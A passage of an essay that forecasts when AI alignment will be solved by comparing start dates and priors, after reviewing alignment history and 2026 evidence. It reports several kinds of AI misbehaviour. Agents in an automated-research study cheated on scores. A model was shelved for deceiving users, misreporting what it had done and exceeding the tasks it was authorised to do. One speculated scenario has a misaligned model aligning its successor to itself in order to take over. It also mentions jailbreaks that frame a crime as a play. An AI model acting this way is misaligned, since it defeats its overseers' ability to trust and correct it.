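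One of its early successes was InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Leike told Wiblin that people preferred a small InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger. InstructGPT also followed instructions in German and other languages, although almost all its training examples were in English. Leike found this encouraging but puzzling, because nobody knew why the training had carried over. Such training didn't always carry over, since users could often reword a request to get GPT-4 to do something it had learned to refuse, for instance by presenting a crime as part of a play.

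Leike illustrated the remaining problem with a model that writes computer code. Its trainers want it to learn not to write bugs, but they can only penalise the bugs they find. Their feedback fits the rule "don't write bugs" and the rule "don't write bugs that humans find" equally well. A solution would have to ensure that the model follows the rule its trainers meant, even when they can't check its work. Taylor and colleagues had described much the same difficulty in 2016, using the example of a system that hides plagiarism from a reader.

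These models partly solved the problem in "The Monkey's Paw". A system that has learned from human writing what people usually mean when they wish for £200 is less likely to grant the wish by causing a fatal accident. But Wiener wanted to be certain of a machine's purpose, and neither he nor Soares and Fallenstein would have accepted a safeguard that a user could bypass by saying the request was for a play.

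### Four years to align superintelligence

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team would try to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years, using 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far. OpenAI asked how people could ensure that AI systems much smarter than themselves follow human intent. Human feedback would not be enough, it said, because people can't reliably judge the work of such systems.

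The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a very large scale. The team wanted to use AI to help people evaluate difficult work, to search automatically for bad behaviour and for problems inside the models, and to deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

Leike set out a four-year timetable in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), an interview for the podcast AXRP. The team aimed to know after two years which techniques would make an automated researcher trustworthy, and to have mostly finished building one after three. People and automated researchers would then spend the last year working out how to align superintelligence. Leike stressed that the automated researcher was only a means to that end, so building it would not have met the deadline.

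The announcement also defined success, which few statements of the problem do. According to a footnote, a solution would include evidence and arguments that convince the machine-learning and safety community that the problem has been solved. Forecasters can check whether this has happened, but it is a weaker test than a mathematical proof. Leike told Filan that he feared a situation in which most people thought a system was probably aligned, a few experts remained worried, and each week of delay cost a lot of money.

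A missed deadline would also have been poor evidence that alignment is hard if the cause was slow AI progress. Leike said that if progress slowed and no model was good enough to do the research, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. He considered GPT-4 too weak to be of much use.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it, too soon for the team to test the plan. Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 over concerns about the priority it gave to safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike*, and he now heads alignment research at Anthropic. Sutskever left the same month. The team's July 2027 deadline has not yet passed.

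This restatement is the closest since 2017 to the older versions of the problem. A system that followed human intent while being much smarter than people would satisfy Good's condition and most of Wiener's, though Leike treated whose values it should follow as a separate question. Soares and Fallenstein would probably have accepted the goal too, but they might have wanted a theory of why the solution works, not just evidence that convinced other researchers.

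The plan also resembles Good's hope that a docile machine would help. Good had left open the task of making the first such machine, and the Superalignment team took it on.

### Aligning only the next generation

In the interview with Wiblin, Leike replaced the problem with an easier one. He said he didn't know how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and that perhaps nobody alive today could work it out. But he thought people might not have to, because they need to align only the next generation of models, which he called GPT-N+1, well enough to trust them with alignment research.

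He argued that if human researchers can align a model about as capable as themselves, that model should be able to do the same research and align a slightly more capable successor. The successor could then align the next one, and so on up to superintelligence. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) wrote more bluntly that "our job is not to align superintelligence directly". He thought people needed only to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust to do it well.

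Under this formulation, people would finish their part by building such a model, possibly long before anyone knew how to align superintelligence. By the standards of Wiener and the 2014 agenda, that would be a promising method but not a solution, because later models would remain aligned only if every step succeeded. If each of ten generations independently had a 95% chance of aligning the next, the whole sequence would have about a 60% chance of succeeding.

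Filan raised a difficulty with the first step: an automated researcher would have to be creative, plan towards a goal and understand misalignment very well, and a system with those abilities might already be dangerous. He also wondered what would be left for it to solve if people could make it safe. Leike answered that people could give the system small, separate tasks, such as suggesting a follow-up experiment to a paper, and combine the results, so that it wouldn't need long-term goals. He also expected aligning a superintelligence to raise further problems, because it would be far more capable and do many things besides research. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a commentary on the 2023 announcement, welcomed the commitment but expressed doubt that the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier.

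A later objection is that automated researchers could make mistakes that go unnoticed, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research requires judgements that are hard to check, so its results might look convincing and still contain a serious error that neither people nor machines notice. People would then trust the next model when they shouldn't. A reader who replied to Leike's 2026 essay explained that this could be worse than ordinary scientific error, because different groups of scientists tend to make different mistakes and catch each other's, whereas many copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

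Leike answers in the essay that people will be able to understand the work of a human-level researcher because alignment is their own field. In 2023, however, he had told Wiblin that a reader might miss some flaws in an alignment paper written by a machine, and that fake research by people has sometimes gone undetected for decades. His argument therefore depends on better ways of checking research as well as on researchers who understand the subject.

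### The evidence from 2026

In his 2026 essay, Leike explained why he had become more optimistic. Early in 2025, he had been getting nervous because models trained heavily by reinforcement learning often deceived people or cheated on tests. By the end of that year, newer models from several companies behaved much better in automated audits. Anthropic had reduced one kind of harmful behaviour by AI agents to almost nothing with simple additions to the training data. Leike called this alignment "on easy mode" because people could still read and understand what the models produced. He said that the hard problem, aligning models whose work people can't follow, remained unsolved.

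Other people close to the research make a similar distinction, although they disagree about how much of the problem is left. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

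*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the most direct test of automated alignment research so far. It covers ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, reward hacking and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small language model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the agents could continue for up to 48 hours.

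Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. They combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one test score unimproved got zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents. The agents found methods that improved the hidden test scores for all ten failures, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

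As a human baseline, 28 people with experience in AI safety research proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The people had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

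Chen and colleagues also tried a small version of Leike's plan. They had a slightly less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging evidence for a single step between two models of similar ability, when people already know which failures to look for and can measure them.

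The work by Chen and colleagues is not evidence that anyone can solve the harder problem. Agents can't improve a score for a failure that nobody has discovered, and the researchers didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. They also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from confirmed cheating, but they note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

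A month later, a new model failed the easier test that Leike had proposed. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't met its safety and alignment standards. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it had also become better at finishing complex tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make an agent persist through obstacles without exceeding its permission.

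OpenAI's tests caught these problems, so they weren't the kind of hidden error that Bowkis and colleagues fear. But a more capable model was worse than its predecessor at staying within its instructions, and OpenAI still had to investigate why. It would be hard to call alignment solved even for the next generation of models, let alone for superintelligence.

### A record of three to nine years

The alignment problem had already been stated, and sustained work on it had begun, before the restatements that started in 2017. Even learning from human judgements predates 2017. Christiano and colleagues cite similar work going back to 2011 and present their own contribution as making the approach practical for deep learning.

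The argument for a late date is stronger if "start" means when success became possible. Someone who thinks alignment requires experiments on systems that understand ordinary language could reasonably count from about 2021. If it requires a capable automated researcher, even 2023 is too early, because Leike found GPT-4 too weak for the work. Such a forecaster might start in 2026 or think the right date is still to come. The time-invariant rule would not help in either case, because there would be no elapsed years to use.

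The remaining possibility is that deep learning changed the problem so much that the old failures are no longer relevant. That depends on how much a change of paradigm should affect the count.

| Possible start | Elapsed years | Ten-year chance (time-invariant rule) | Ten-year chance (first-trial probability 1/100) | Even-chance date (time-invariant rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals learned from comparisons, 2017 | 9 | 53% | 8.5% | End of 2035 |
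| Training and acquired objectives separated, 2019 | 7 | 59% | 8.6% | End of 2033 |
| Language models become the main subject, 2021 | 5 | 67% | 8.8% | End of 2031 |
| Superalignment team announced, 2023 | 3 | 77% | 8.9% | End of 2029 |

The time-invariant rule gives high percentages because the record is short, not because researchers have made progress. A few years of failure are consistent with almost any belief about how hard the problem is.

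| First-trial probability | Chance of 3 failures in a row (from 2023) | 9 failures (from 2017) | 66 failures (from 1960) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 25% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 1/10 | 75% | 50% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 97% | 92% | 60% |

A forecaster who began with equal trust in 1/10 and 1/100 would favour 1/100 by only 1.3 to 1 after three failed years, and by 1.8 to 1 after nine. With so little evidence, her forecast depends mostly on her starting belief. It also depends on small counting decisions that would make almost no difference to a count from 1960. OpenAI announced its team in July 2023, so counting in half-years gives 3.5 elapsed years instead of three and lowers the ten-year chance from 77% to 74%.

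A forecast based only on elapsed time can differ widely from other evidence, as the Superalignment deadline shows. Counting from July 2023, when OpenAI announced the team, the time-invariant rule gives a 12.5% chance at the end of 2026 that someone will solve alignment by July 2027. The Metaculus forecasters put the chance that OpenAI will announce a solution by then at 1%. These are different events, since another group might succeed, but the forecasters could also take into account that the team no longer exists, which the rule ignores.

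## Does a change of paradigm restart the clock?

Suppose a forecaster accepts that Wiener stated the alignment problem in 1960, but thinks deep learning turned it into a different kind of problem in about 2017. The time-invariant rule gives a 13% chance of a solution by the end of 2036 if she keeps counting from 1960, and 53% if she restarts the count in 2017. She could also decide that the count hasn't begun, because nobody has yet had an AI system on which an attempt to solve the problem would be informative.

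Researchers have defended views that fit each of these choices. They were arguing about how hard alignment is, so applying their views to elapsed-time forecasts requires inference.

### Values learned from human text

The case for restarting the clock begins with the unexpected way machines came to understand people. In 2019, according to Transformer, leading researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun debated whether AI would ever understand human values. The dominant method then was trial and error in simulated environments. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, and it wasn't clear how anyone could teach such a system what people care about.

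Large language models first learn to predict huge amounts of human writing, a stage called pretraining. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough, told Transformer that the resulting model "understands human values fairly innately now". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that models inherit many humanlike motivations from pretraining.

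If they are right, earlier failures to write down human values are weak evidence about the chance of success now. Developers may be able to point a model towards values it has already learned, even though nobody could have specified them in code. Similarly, a witness who can't describe a face well enough for an artist to draw it may still pick it out of a set of photographs.

The success of simple additions to the training data, which Leike describes in *Alignment is not solved*, fits this view, because we would expect it if later training only had to bring out something the model already contained. Leike doesn't argue there that models absorb their values from text, and he adds in a footnote that it would also be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable. Pretraining may supply both good and bad characters, and later training may determine which one the model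 adopts.

Also, less of the early work consisted of writing values down than the argument for restarting implies. Yudkowsky, in his 2001 design, and Soares and Fallenstein, in their 2014 agenda, already expected machines to learn values. Pretraining has led to a lot of progress on a part of the problem that these researchers didn't consider the hardest.

Researchers disagree about whether it has also given models the right motivations. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he would probably choose the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus over that of a median human, though it would be close. Yudkowsky replied that Opus had covered "not more than one millionth" of the distance to that standard. He thinks the system that plays the character of Opus has odd preferences of its own, and that if the system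 had far more options, none of those preferences would lead to what people would want.

Hubinger answered that the comparison depends on how the extrapolation works, since Claude would generally defer to a reasonable extrapolation of what people want. Another reader objected that a rock with "just ask Evan" written on it would then do even better. The exchange didn't settle the matter, because good behaviour today is compatible with either view of what causes it, but it shows that a forecaster can't restart the whole count just because models understand human values.

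### Overseeing systems more capable than people

Hubinger argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the hard part of alignment remains. He describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. If people can read a record of what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, they can correct the model and check again. They lose that check with a smarter system, because its actions may be too complex to understand and its faults too subtle to notice.

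This problem doesn't depend on how the system learned its values or whether anyone wrote them down. The ultraintelligent machine that Good described in 1965 would pose it, and so would the superintelligent systems that OpenAI's team set out to align in 2023. On this view, the problem stayed the same when deep learning changed the tools.

Work on the problem has also continued to fail under the new paradigm. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that his team spent much of 2025 trying to help people oversee difficult tasks whose results are hard to score, and made little progress. The team doesn't really know why, but its best guess is that the tasks for which it had reliable human judgements don't benefit from extended reasoning, so its methods had nothing to improve.

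Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for overseeing stronger models had worked better than he expected, although researchers had put less effort into them than he had hoped. He still expects many methods to fail once models far exceed human ability.

All this supports the view that the problem is the same, but a single count from 1960 also requires the early failures to be evidence about the chance of success now. Hubinger thinks researchers have not really encountered the hard version of outer alignment yet, because people can still directly review what current models do and understand it. Similarly, a laboratory that had never obtained a sample of a pathogen could work on the right disease for decades without learning much about how hard the vaccine would be to make. Someone who accepts Hubinger's whole argument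 could therefore reasonably reject both the restart in 2017 and the count from 1960.

### Attempts on systems that don't exist yet

On If Anyone Builds It, the website of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity would probably have little trouble aligning artificial superintelligence if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But they think people would very likely agree on a wrong answer if they had three hundred years to develop theories but couldn't see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter.

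Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, which scholars considered and largely rejected until Galileo saw through a telescope that moons orbit Jupiter. Astronomers could survive being wrong until the evidence arrived. With superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the evidence against a wrong theory would be a disaster that left nobody to improve the theory.

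The comparison is stronger because the astronomers weren't necessarily careless. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan argued in *The Philosophy of Progress* (1981) that sixteenth-century astronomers could reasonably work on Copernicus's theory but, given the evidence at the time, could not reasonably accept it as the best account available. Careful alignment researchers could end up in the same position.

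But Copernicus had proposed the better theory before telescope observations could support it. Someone could likewise find a sound alignment method before superhuman systems exist, and nobody would be sure of it until later. Whether the early years count as attempts depends on whether "solved" means having a method that works or knowing that it works. OpenAI's 2023 definition requires knowing that it works, because a solution has to convince other researchers.

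Experiments on weaker systems aren't worthless either. In early 2024, Hubinger gave three reasons why models might come to behave well for the wrong reasons, with his chance that each would prove catastrophic. Two years later he reviewed them in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*:

- Pretraining might produce a misaligned model by itself. He had put this at 5–10% and lowered it to 1–5%, because models trained only to predict text had remained predictors and had not turned into agents with goals.
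- Further training might accidentally favour a misaligned character, which he had put at 10–15%. Researchers have seen this happen, but only with characters that were easy to detect, often because they wrote their bad intentions into their reasoning.
- Extensive training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, might reward seeking power and resources. He had put this at 20–25% and still considers it the most worrying, because researchers have hardly encountered it.

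He also thinks researchers can probably begin studying the danger from long tasks by deliberately training misaligned models. Such studies are partial attempts at the hard problem, and their results can change a forecaster's view of it. Leike describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", which is compatible with this because failure at an easy version would make success at the hard one look less likely.

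In a reply to Hubinger, Garriga-Alonso rejected the premise that the first serious mistake would be fatal. He argued that people can fail many times and learn from it, as engineers do when a bridge falls, because no single new model will be able to overpower everyone else. His reasons were that training a new model takes a lot of capital, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been smooth. Hubinger answered that a misaligned model wouldn't need to take over directly. If people used it to design its successor, it could align the successor to itself and leave the takeover to a more capable system.

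The disagreement matters a great deal for a forecaster who thinks the count hasn't started. She can't use the time-invariant rule, because no years have elapsed, but she can still use a semi-informative prior. Suppose superhuman systems arrive at the end of 2031, each later year allows one attempt, and the first-trial probability is 1/50. The chance of success by the end of 2036 is then 5/54, or about 9%, if it's possible to try again after a failure, and 2% if the first failure ends all attempts.

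Yudkowsky and Soares might choose a much higher first-trial probability than 1/50. If having little trouble in a hundred years means a 90% chance of success, the formula gives about 1/12. Their pessimism comes mainly from the lack of retries, whereas an elapsed-time rule assumes that retries are available.

### Kuhn and Laudan on whether a problem survives

Historians and philosophers of science have argued about whether scientists on either side of a revolution are working on the same problem. In *The Nature and Necessity of Scientific Revolutions*, a chapter of his 1962 book, the historian Thomas Kuhn argued that a paradigm gives a scientific community its problems and its standards for solving them, as well as its theories. When the paradigm changes, scientists may hand an old problem to another field or declare it unscientific.

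Three of Kuhn's cases would cause a forecaster different difficulties. In the first, Newton and many physicists who accepted his laws tried to explain gravity mechanically, by particles acting on each other through contact. They failed, and by the middle of the eighteenth century almost everyone accepted that attraction was simply a property of matter. Einstein explained the attraction in the twentieth century. A forecaster who counted every year since Newton would have included many when hardly anyone was working on the problem, but one who took it off her list in 1750 would have missed its solution.

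Chemists were once expected to explain why some substances are acidic and others metallic or combustible. The phlogiston theory, which attributed burning to a substance that escapes from the burning material, explained why metals resemble one another. Lavoisier's new paradigm set this work back. It discarded that explanation, and for much of the nineteenth century chemists didn't fault a theory for failing to explain such qualities. Another change of paradigm, quantum mechanics, made the problem respectable again, and chemists can now explain many of these qualities.

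Nineteenth-century physicists also tried to design a mechanical ether, a material medium to carry light waves. None succeeded, and in the early twentieth century physicists stopped trying because their theories no longer needed one. Someone forecasting from the years of failure alone would have kept lowering the chance of finding the ether, but would never have concluded that it didn't exist.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn thought that rival paradigms can't be judged on one scale because each has its own problems, concepts and methods. That seems to favour restarting the clock. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change* warns against reading him as claiming total discontinuity. He thought a new paradigm could replace the old one "in whole or in part", and that later scientists keep many of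 the old instruments, procedures and terms. His account is therefore compatible with counting part of the earlier record.

Laudan offers a more direct way to identify a problem. He held that a theory solves a problem if, together with the starting conditions, it entails a description of the facts that raised the problem. He could then say that Einstein's theory solves the problem of free fall better than Newton's, because both have to account for the same falling stone even though they describe space, time and mass very differently.

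By that test, alignment remained the same problem after the shift to deep learning. A factory that bankrupts its owner and an AI agent that exceeds its authority both fail to do what the people responsible for them intend, and we can describe that failure without mentioning how they were built. But a broad enough description makes almost any two problems the same. Laudan conceded that his approach still needed clear criteria for telling one problem from another. His account doesn't determine whether controlling a checkers program and controlling a superintelligence are the same problem.

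The boundary between paradigms is also uncertain. Laudan thought a research tradition could survive changes even to its core assumptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this seems to make it arbitrary to say when one tradition has replaced another. 2017 is only a convenient date for the shift in alignment research, since value learning was on the agenda before then and work on abstract agents continued afterwards.

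Alignment may survive changes of paradigm better than some of Kuhn's examples did. Physicists could abandon the ether because they no longer needed it, but people would still need AI systems to do what they intend even if researchers stopped finding the problem interesting.

Even so, the chance of solving a problem can change while the problem stays the same. Laboratories that learn to grow a pathogen outside the body have a much better chance of making a vaccine against the disease it causes. A forecaster therefore needs a view about the chance of solving the problem, and three models of that chance lead to different conclusions from the same record.

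### Three models of the same record

All three models use a first-trial probability of 1/50. The record is 57 years of failure from 1960 to 2017, followed by nine more to the end of 2026.

The single clock assumes that one unknown yearly chance of success has applied since 1960, so all 66 years without success lower the forecast. This assumption suits someone who thinks every approach faces the same difficulty, such as judging the work of a more capable system.

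The late start assumes that success was impossible before 2017, which makes sense if a solution requires experiments on deep-learning systems. On that assumption, the 57 earlier failures were bound to happen, so they don't affect the forecast.

The fresh draw assumes that success was possible before 2017, but the change of paradigm then replaced the old chance with a new, independent one. It suits someone who thinks researchers could have succeeded by writing down values but didn't, and then moved to a method whose chance of success is unrelated to the old one's.

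| Model | Chance of 57 failures, 1960–2017 | Chance of 9 more, given those | Chance of the whole record | Ten-year chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single clock | 46% | 92% | 43% | 8.0% |
| Late start | 100% | 84% | 84% | 14.7% |
| Fresh draw | 46% | 84% | 39% | 14.7% |

The late start and the fresh draw give the same forecast because both start in 2017 with a chance of 1/50 and include the nine failures since. The formula gives 10/(50+9+9), or 14.7%. The single clock includes 66 failures, so the formula gives 10/(50+66+9), or 8.0%.

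The single clock and the late start give different forecasts for the 57 years before 2017. The single clock gives a 54% chance that somebody would have solved the problem in that time, and nobody did. The late start gives no chance, which fits the failures perfectly. It fits slightly worse after 2017, when it gives a slightly higher chance of success than the single clock does. Overall, the record is about twice as likely on the late start (84% against 43%).

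The fresh draw and the single clock do equally well on the early years, because both gave a 54% chance of success in them. After 2017 the fresh draw does worse. The single clock takes account of the 57 earlier failures and so gives only an 8% chance of success in the next nine years, while the fresh draw ignores them and gives 16%. Multiplying the fresh draw's chances of failure in the two periods, 49/106 and 49/58, gives 39%, a little below the single clock's 43%.

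A forecaster who began with equal trust in the single clock and the late start should now favour the late start by 2 to 1, and her combined ten-year chance is 12.5%. If she instead began with equal trust in the single clock and the fresh draw, she should favour the single clock by about 1.1 to 1, and her combined chance is 11.2%. These shifts depend heavily on the first-trial probability. With Laplace's rule, the record favours the late start over the single clock by 6.7 to 1 and the single clock over the fresh draw by 8.7 to 1. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, it favours the late start over the single clock by only 1.2 to 1, and the single clock and the fresh draw are practically tied.

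The record's support for the late start is easy to overrate, because any theory on which success was impossible predicts a run of failures perfectly. The view that no informative attempt has yet happened and the view that alignment is impossible both give the whole record a probability of 100%, which is higher than the late start gives it. The forecaster needs a reason from outside the record for thinking that nobody could have succeeded before 2017. If she chooses 2017 because the earlier years were failures, she shouldn't then count those failures as evidence for her choice.

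Much of the late start's advantage also comes from the assumption in this version of the single clock that success was as likely in 1965 as in 2015, even though hardly anyone worked on alignment before 2000. If the single clock starts in 2000 instead, the record of 26 failures has a probability of 65%, and the late start's advantage falls from 2:1 to 1.3:1. The two forecasts also move closer together, to 11.8% and 14.7%.

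A different weakness of the fresh draw is that it raises the forecast only because the forecaster assumes the new version of the problem looked as easy in 2017 as the old one did in 1960. If she thinks it looked about half as promising, with a first-trial probability of 1/107, the fresh draw also gives 8.0%. As with Davidson's ancient start dates, a lower first-trial probability can reduce the forecast as much as counting the earlier failures does.

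### Counting part of the earlier record

Most people who think deep learning changed the problem probably don't believe that it made every earlier failure irrelevant. Carry-over, the fraction of the years before the change that still counts as evidence, offers a compromise. If c is that fraction, the time-invariant rule becomes

ten-year chance = 10/(57c + 9 + 10)

| Fraction of the 57 earlier years counted | Elapsed years | Ten-year chance |
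|---|---|---|
| All | 66 | 13% |
| Three quarters | 51.75 | 16% |
| Half | 37.5 | 21% |
| One quarter | 23.25 | 30% |
| None | 9 | 53% |

Counting half the years gives a forecast of 21%, which is lower than the 33% from averaging the forecast that counts all of them (13%) and the one that counts none (53%).

Averaging the two forecasts gives a different result from averaging the two counts of years, because the elapsed years are in the denominator. Removing half of the 57 early years raises the forecast by 8 percentage points, and removing the other half raises it by another 32. The average forecast of 33% corresponds to counting only a fifth of the early years.

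The two calculations also reflect different beliefs. Someone who counts half the years is sure that each early failure is worth half a recent one. She might think that failed work on making agents accept correction still matters but failed work on writing down values doesn't. Someone who averages the forecasts thinks the early failures either count fully or don't count at all, with even odds. That fits a person who can't decide whether pretraining has removed the main difficulty. Someone who considers every fraction from none to all equally likely gets 24%.

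The even chances must be the forecaster's current probabilities, after she has considered the record. She can't use the time-invariant rule to calculate them, because the rule treats success on the start date as certain and so gives no usable probability for the failures already seen.

If alignment is still unsolved at the end of 2036, the person who counted half the early years would lower her ten-year chance from 21% to 17%. The person who averaged the two forecasts would also learn something about whether the early years count, because ten more years without a solution had a probability of 87% if they do and only 47% if they don't. She would then put a 65% chance on the early years counting, and her forecast would fall from 33% to 20%.

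The dispute looks smaller if the forecaster leaves out the years in which hardly anyone was trying. Of the 57 years before 2017, only the 17 from 2000 onwards contain much sustained work. Counting all 17 gives a ten-year chance of 28%, counting half gives 36%, and counting none still gives 53%. Averaging the two extremes gives 40%, so the gap between averaging and counting half shrinks from 12 percentage points to four.

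## How much the forecast moves with the start date

Two forecasters can agree about the state of alignment research and use the same formula, yet reach different forecasts because one counts from 1960 and the other from 2023. The gap between their forecasts depends mostly on how hard they thought the problem was at the start.

The table gives the ten-year chance for seven of the candidate dates. The first-trial probabilities 1/50 and 1/300 are Davidson's optimistic and conservative estimates, which he based on ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. The optimistic estimate implies a 50% chance of success within about 50 years of starting, and the conservative estimate implies a 25% chance within a century.

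| Start date | Elapsed years | Time-invariant rule | First-trial probability 1/50 | 1/100 | 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960, Wiener's article | 66 | 13% | 8.0% | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| 1965, Good's paper | 61 | 14% | 8.3% | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| 2000, Singularity Institute founded | 26 | 28% | 11.8% | 7.4% | 3.0% |
| 2014, MIRI's agenda | 12 | 45% | 14.1% | 8.3% | 3.1% |
| 2016, machine-learning agendas | 10 | 50% | 14.5% | 8.4% | 3.1% |
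| 2017, goals learned from comparisons | 9 | 53% | 14.7% | 8.5% | 3.1% |
| 2023, Superalignment team announced | 3 | 77% | 16.1% | 8.9% | 3.2% |

To see where one of these figures comes from, take the 2000 start date with a first-trial probability of 1/50. By the end of 2026 there have been 26 failed years, so the chance of a solution in 2027 is 1/(50+26), or 1/76. Each further failure adds one to the denominator, which brings the chance in 2036 to 1/85 if the problem is still open by then. The chance of failing in all ten years is

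75/76 × 76/77 × … × 84/85 = 75/85 = 88.2%

and the remaining 11.8% is the chance of at least one success.

The time-invariant forecast rises almost sixfold from the first row to the last, while the forecast with 1/50 doubles and the one with 1/300 rises by a fifth.

### The first-trial probability as extra years of failure

The semi-informative formula, t/(N+n+t−1), is the time-invariant rule with N−1 years added to the elapsed time. Starting with 1/50 therefore gives the same forecasts as using the time-invariant rule with 49 more years of failure before the start date. For example, counting from 2014 with 1/50 gives 12 real years and 49 added ones, or 61 in all. The time-invariant rule counted from 1965 also uses 61 years, so both forecasts are 14.1%.

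With 1/300 there are 299 imaginary years, so the 63 real years between 1960 and 2023 make little difference to the total. The start date matters only when the elapsed years are large compared with N.

The time-invariant rule adds no imaginary years, so its forecast depends entirely on the start date. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it on short records of hard problems, but consider it safe once the record is long enough to outweigh the forecaster's initial beliefs.

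With a 1960 start date, the time-invariant forecast is still 1.6 times the forecast with 1/50, and with a 2023 start date it is nearly five times as high. The two would come within a tenth of each other only after about 480 years without a solution to alignment.

Davidson gives the example of someone who knows that a new building has stood for a month and guesses that it will stand for another month, ignoring that most buildings last much longer. Someone counting from 2023 would make the same mistake if they expected alignment to be solved within another three years just because three years have passed.

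The start date seems to matter more if the forecaster states an even-chance date instead of a ten-year chance. The even-chance date is N−1+n years after the end of 2026, so moving the start date from 1960 to 2023 brings it 63 years closer whatever the value of N. It moves from 2092 to 2029 under the time-invariant rule, from 2141 to 2078 with 1/50, and from 2391 to 2328 with 1/300. In the last case the ten-year chance rises by only half a percentage point, which is the change that should matter to someone deciding what to do in the next decade.

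### How sure the forecaster was at the start

All these figures assume one virtual success. That number reflects how confident the forecaster was in the first-trial probability, and it affects how much the start date matters. With half a virtual success, each failed year lowers the forecast as much as two would with one virtual success, while with ten, it takes ten failed years to have the effect of one. The next table uses a first-trial probability of 1/50.

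| Virtual successes | 1960 | 2000 | 2014 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.1% | 8.7% | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 8.0% | 11.8% | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 18.0% |

The less sure a forecaster was at the start about the yearly chance of solving alignment, the more she learns from each year of failure, and the more the start date affects her forecast. If she was very sure of that chance, the start date hardly matters.

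Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. He thinks a value of 10 makes the estimate change too slowly, because a forecaster who starts at 1/100 and then sees a century of failure should lower her estimate by more than a tenth. He thinks 0.1 makes it change too quickly, because only 50 failures, which wouldn't be very surprising, would cut a 1/100 estimate to 1/600. Within his preferred range, moving the start date from 1960 to 2023 multiplies the forecast by 2.0 to 2.8 if the first-trial probability is 1/50.

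### The date and the first-trial probability belong together

Counting from 1960 with a first-trial probability of 1/50 gives the same forecast as counting from 2000 with 1/90, from 2014 with 1/104, or from 2023 with 1/113. With a first-trial probability of 1/N, only the sum of N and the elapsed years matters, as it did for Davidson's ancient start dates. That sum is 116 in all four cases (for 1960, 50 + 66).

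These forecasters agree on the chance of success over any period, not just the next ten years. If alignment is still unsolved at the end of 2036, they will all lower their ten-year chance from 8.0% to 7.4%.

This makes it easy to discard evidence by accident. Suppose a forecaster has been counting from 1960 with 1/50. She reads that sustained work on alignment began in 2000, so she changes the date but nothing else. Her forecast rises from 8.0% to 11.8% because keeping 1/50 drops 40 years of failure from the calculation, even though she has learned nothing new about how close anyone is to a solution. To keep those years as evidence, she would have to change 1/50 to 1/90 when she changes the date.

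She may have good reason to drop them. If hardly anyone was working on alignment before 2000, she can learn very little from those years, and 11.8% is the better forecast. But in that case she should say that she considers the early failures uninformative, because changing the start date doesn't by itself justify leaving them out.

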